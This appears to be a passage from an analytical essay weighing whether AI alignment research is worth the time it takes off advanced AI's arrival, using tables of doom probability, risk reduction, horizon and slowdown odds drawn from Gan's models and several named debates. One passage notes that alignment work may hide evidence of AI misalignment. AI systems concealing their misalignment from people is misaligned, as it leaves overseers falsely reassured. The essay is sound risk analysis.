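- The time removed, τ, runs from four days, for Christiano's guess about his own work, to 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT.
- The horizon, L, runs from 18 years to Bostrom's 1,400. The low figure is what a life expectancy of 40 years is worth at a 3 percent discount rate if people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, since 1/(0.025 + 0.03) is about 18.
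- The value of an extra year for safety, h, runs from a tenth of McAleese's guess to 6 points. The high figure comes from Gan, who assumes that a 12-month pause could lower a 10 percent risk to 3.8 percent.
- The yearly chance of a halt, s, runs from 1.3 to 5.4 percent, the range implied by the *AI 2040* authors' odds.

With h or s included, the basic formula uses δ minus the risk that the lost months would have removed (hτ or sτp).

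| Input | Low and high value | Net value, p = 10% | Net value, p = 99% | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | | +20 days | −61 days | |
| δ | 0.02 and 2 points | −6 and +285 days | −87 and +204 days | 0.06 points at 10%, 0.61 at 99% |
| τ | 4 days and 16 weeks | +29 and +18 days | +25 and −81 days | 10 months at 10%, 30 days at 99% |
| L | 18 and 1,400 years | +4 days and +2.8 years | −77 days and +2.6 years | 12 years at 10%, about 120 at 99% |
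| h | 0.1 and 6 points a year | +17 and −200 days | −65 and −281 days | 0.55 points at 10%, none at 99% |
| s | 1.3 and 5.4 percent a year | +15 and 0 days | −108 and −257 days | 5.5 percent at 10%, none at 99% |

At a p of 10 percent, a small δ or a large h makes the research net negative, and the highest s brings its net value almost exactly to zero. No value in the range for τ or L reverses the verdict. So an optimist checking their conclusion should worry more about h than about whether p is 5 or 15 percent. McAleese's guess for h, one point a year, is almost twice the break-even value.

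At 99 percent, a large δ, a small τ or a long L makes the research worth doing, while an h or s above zero only increases the loss. Good news about the project or about life after a safe arrival can therefore easily reverse a pessimist's verdict, but learning that the lost months would have been useful can only confirm it.

### Two inputs together

The reduction in risk needed to break even depends heavily on the horizon. The next table shows it in percentage points.

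| Horizon (L) | p = 10%, 3 months lost | p = 99%, 1 month lost | p = 99%, 3 months lost | p = 99%, 1 year lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| 100 years | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 1,400 years | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.07 |

A pessimist who expects survivors to live 1,400 years needs only 0.018 points to accept a loss of three months. That is less than a third of what an optimist needs if they expect ordinary lifespans. Two people can therefore disagree completely about doom and still have the "wrong" one support the research, because they also disagree about medicine. (Bostrom's own formula lowers the pessimist's figure a little further, to 0.012 points, because it also counts the people who would die of ordinary causes while waiting.)

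But a long horizon favors the research only if the research reduces the risk once the lost time is counted. With L at 1,400, p at 99 percent and h at one point a year, the research causes a loss of almost a year per person instead of a gain of 2.6, because added risk takes away more years when lives are longer. The break-even h is about 0.73 points a year.

Anyone who changes both L and s, the yearly chance of a halt, has to decide what happens after the halt. If it leads to safe superintelligence later, people who live through it still get their 1,400 years, and an s of just 0.75 percent is enough to make the research net negative at a p of 99 percent. If it leaves everyone with an ordinary 40 years, missing it is a much smaller loss. Going ahead with the AI gives each person a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years, or 14 years on average, so the halt would have given them only 26 more. At an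 s of 1.3 percent, missing the chance of a halt then loses each person about a month on average, and the research still gains about two and a half years.

### Inputs that move together

Both tables treat the inputs as independent, but they often have a common cause. The clearest example is how productive safety research is. If safety research is unproductive, the work that people were going to do anyway leaves a lot of risk, so p is high, and an extra project removes little risk, so δ is low.

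Gan's model of how an AI company divides its computing power shows how strong this link could be. The company raises the share for safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking computing power away from serving customers. Gan then varies the productivity of safety research from its level in the main version of the model, while keeping the underlying danger of the AI the same.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety | Points removed |
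|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the main version | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 |
| Main version | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17.0 |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5.2 |
| A quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the risk almost doubles, while the benefit of the same extra research falls by about 94 percent. Someone who raised p from 51 to 98 percent without changing δ would overestimate that benefit by a factor of 17.

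Someone could also put the risk at 97.9 percent because they think AI is very dangerous, even if they think safety research is as productive as in Gan's main version. In Gan's model, the extra research would then remove almost 7 percentage points of risk instead of 1.2. So when a pessimist gives their p, it helps to ask whether they think AI is unusually dangerous or research is unusually hard.

*Seth Herd's Shortform* describes a group that believes doom is about 99 percent likely and therefore tries to stop AGI research entirely. The group knows this probably won't work but considers it the least doomed strategy. A high p alone doesn't lead to that strategy. If the group expected an alignment project to lower p by 2 percentage points, it should want the project even if it brought AGI three months closer. The group must also think that δ is small, that the lost time is valuable, or both.

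The value of an extra year, h, also depends on how productive alignment research is. Suppose h is one point a year and all of it comes from alignment research. A project that removes 0.2 points is then worth 0.2 years of the field's ordinary progress, but it brings AI 0.25 years closer, so it makes doom slightly more likely. If all alignment research is half as productive, the project removes 0.1 points and a year of research removes 0.5. The project is still worth 0.2 years of progress, which is less than the 0.25 years lost. Halving δ, the project's own reduction, without halving h would make the project look much worse than it is.

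Other inputs may also be correlated. A method that companies find very useful probably reaches more systems, which raises δ, but it brings in more money too, which raises τ. An AI that can cure ageing is presumably closer to being able to kill everyone than one that can only write software. A horizon of 1,400 years is therefore hard to reconcile with a low p that assumes AI stays weak.

### Averaging over doom estimates

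Many people don't have a single doom estimate. Suppose someone thinks alignment is either fairly easy, which makes p 10 percent, or nearly impossible, which makes it 99 percent, and gives each view a 50 percent chance. Their average p is 54.5 percent.

If the research removes 0.2 points in both cases, using that average in the formula is enough. It gives a loss of 20 days, which is also the average of a 20-day gain and a 61-day loss.

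This shortcut fails if δ depends on p. Suppose the research raises the odds of survival by about 2.3 percent whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible. It then removes 0.2 percentage points of risk in the easy case but only 0.02 in the nearly impossible one, an average of 0.11. The research gains 20 days in the first case and loses 87 in the second, an average loss of 33 days.

If the same person instead calculates δ from the average p of 54.5 percent, a 2.3 percent rise in the odds removes 0.56 points, and the research seems to gain 32 days. This shortcut turns a loss into a gain because it treats survival as close to a coin flip, where a small rise in the odds does the most good. The person actually believes that the outcome is nearly settled, but doesn't know which way.

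The safe procedure is to calculate the net value in each case and then average the results. This also shows the value of finding out more. If a test could show, before the research began, whether alignment was easy, people could do the research only if it was. That would gain an average of 10 days per person, compared with a loss of 33 days from doing the research regardless and no gain or loss from not doing it.

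### One project and the whole field

Alignment research as a whole can have positive net value even when a single project, judged alone, has negative net value. Suppose the probability of doom, p, is 99 percent and comes from ten equally hard problems, any one of which is fatal if left unsolved. A project that completely solves one of them lowers p by 0.58 points and brings AI three months closer, for a net loss of four days of life per person. Someone who judged ten such projects separately would reject them all. Together, the ten projects remove the entire risk and bring AI two and a half years closer, and each person gains 39.6 years of life on average. Solving the last problem alone lowers p by 37 points, because the other nine have already been solved.

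Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, a company that doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent learns only about a fifth faster. The work a field has already done can be well worth the time it removed before advanced AI arrives, even if the next project isn't.

The gap between the field's effect and an individual's matters most to people choosing a job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, discusses the dispute over prosaic alignment, which uses methods like today's to align AI systems. Critics say these methods probably won't work on superintelligence, help companies release models sooner, and make a frightening but survivable accident less likely. Defenders say the methods could at least make the next generation or two of AI safe enough to help with alignment research. Halberstadt thinks this debate is highly relevant to an independent researcher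 choosing a topic, but a misguided reason to turn down an alignment job at a leading AI company.

The argument is that many excellent engineers want these jobs. If a worried applicant stays away, the company will hire someone equally good who doesn't care about extinction, so the applicant's own τ is close to zero. Their δ is the difference between the research they would choose and the research the other person would choose. It could be significant if one of them works on methods that might scale to superintelligence and the other only fixes the visible faults of current models. Halberstadt adds that employees have more influence than outsiders, and that a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to apply. People who take the jobs should therefore announce beforehand what would make them leave.

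This is a good argument for one applicant at a company with a long queue. It is weaker if many applicants act on it, and it barely applies to senior researchers whose skills are rare.

### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan's model of computing power covers whole research programmes. In it, a regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe during the 18 months AI takes to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. More safety research leaves less computing power for others. The regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value of the company's services over that period, or about two months' worth.

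The best plan puts more than a third of the computing power into safety at the start and returns to the usual 5 percent by the halfway point in capabilities. Safety knowledge helps with every later model, so it is more useful when acquired early. The plan lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent or, if the AI is less dangerous to begin with, from 25 to 14 percent or from 10 to about 5 percent. In each case it roughly halves the cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − risk).

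The starting risk changes how many points the plan removes but not which plan is best. Customers pay for all of the extra research here, and capabilities research carries on as before, so AI arrives on the same date and τ is zero. The basic model, where p usually decides the verdict, would also favour the research at any p if τ were zero.

The regulator might have to choose a plan before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. For example, research might be more or less productive, its results might carry over poorly to stronger models, or the danger might continue after the 18 months. To keep the problem simple, Gan now has the regulator choose fixed shares of computing power. Gan looks for the division with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the number of points by which the risk exceeds what a regulator who knew the truth could have achieved.

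In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, that regret is never more than 0.28 points, even with larger limits on what customers may lose. The best division of computing power is nearly the same in all ten, so the regulator loses little by committing early. But if research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, even the best available plan leaves a risk of almost 97 percent.

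In the other three possibilities, a chip used for safety research advances capabilities one-fifth as much as a chip used for capabilities research. The regret now reaches 5.9 points. The speed-up adds little to the plan's own risk, which rises only from 58.05 to 58.68 percent with everything else as in the main version. By Gan's formula for the arrival date, the extra safety research brings AI about six days closer, which cancels roughly 4 percent of the benefit.

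The rest of the regret comes from a missed opportunity to shift more computing power to safety research. Because capabilities advance sooner, customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the computing power they gave up. A regulator who knew about this effect could take more computing power from them without exceeding the limit, and could lower the risk to about 53 percent. A regulator who doesn't know can't do this, because customers would lose too much if the effect didn't exist. In one of the three possibilities, the regret is only 0.24 points, because safety research is so weak there that more of it would hardly help.

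So finding out whether safety work advances capabilities would eliminate the worst of the regret, but finding out whether safety work is weak would not improve the worst case. This partly supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendation to measure the capabilities effects of alignment research, although Gan's reason for measuring them is to allow more safety research.

The small speed-up in Gan's model is weak evidence that alignment research in general brings advanced AI only slightly closer. Computing power in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever the company does, so the model leaves out the extra investment that worries Habryka. The model also relies on a guess about how productive safety research is. In a related model, Gan finds that if productivity is below 57 percent of that guess, no plan can keep the monthly risk under a strict limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

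### Doing harm, or doing less good than a slowdown

In their November 2026 exchange about alignment and a slowdown, Herd and cousin_it wrote to each other privately and revised their statements until both were ready to publish. This brought them much closer to agreement than their previous debate had.

Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes two positions. The first is that activism for a slowdown gets too little money, because AI companies move faster than society does. Its example is Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, who made cars safer without working on car technology. The second is that broad arguments can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the project. This position comes with simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. Its top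 priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, a question people now judge mostly by feel.

According to Barlark, the exchange allows that some alignment work may do net harm by hiding evidence that AI systems are misaligned, which leaves people less frightened and less careful. But it compares holding back the work to let accidents happen, then doing it at the last minute, to playing chicken with the headlights off. It suggests that fewer than 5 percent of the alignment staff at AI companies, and a larger share of the capabilities staff, should quit in public protest. If everyone who was worried left, only the optimists would remain. The two conclude that people should work hard on both alignment and a slowdown, and on better models for choosing between them.

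A spreadsheet works well for this question, provided that anyone who raises p also reconsiders δ. But it has to compare a project both with doing nothing and with the best other use of the money. Suppose the money for the reference research could instead pay for a campaign that raises the chance of a successful halt by half a percentage point. The campaign is worth 0.005 × p × 40 years per person, or 7 days at a p of 10 percent and 72 days at 99 percent. The research is the better choice if p is below about 18 percent, and it does net harm if p is above 32 percent. Between those values, the research does good but the campaign does more, so someone who puts p at 25 percent could consistently believe that alignment research is worth doing and decline to fund it.

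A similar comparison applies to a researcher's time. If 1,000 equally productive alignment researchers have four years left before AI arrives, each will contribute four person-years of work. Delaying AI by a day and a half would give the whole field about the same amount. On these assumptions, anyone who can delay AI by more than a day and a half should do that instead of research, and anyone whose research brings AI more than a day and a half closer takes away more alignment research than they contribute. The comparison treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it hardly applies to someone with an unusually good idea.

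*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) compares safety work and a slowdown on a larger scale. In its model, three companies race to reach the most advanced AI, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Without either measure, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. If they instead followed a common limit on capabilities research, set to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. Safety work is clearly worthwhile in this model, but the slowdown removes more than three times as much risk.

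Slowing down looks much less useful in Gan's model of a single company. Allowing that company to cut capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one further point, because the limit on customers' losses allows only about half a month of delay, whereas the common limit adds more than four years.

Such a long slowdown would also be far harder to bring about than a research project, and a company that slowed down alone would achieve much less. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of producing the common limit would lower the risk by about 0.7 points, more than three times as much as the reference research. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.07 points, about a third as much as the research.
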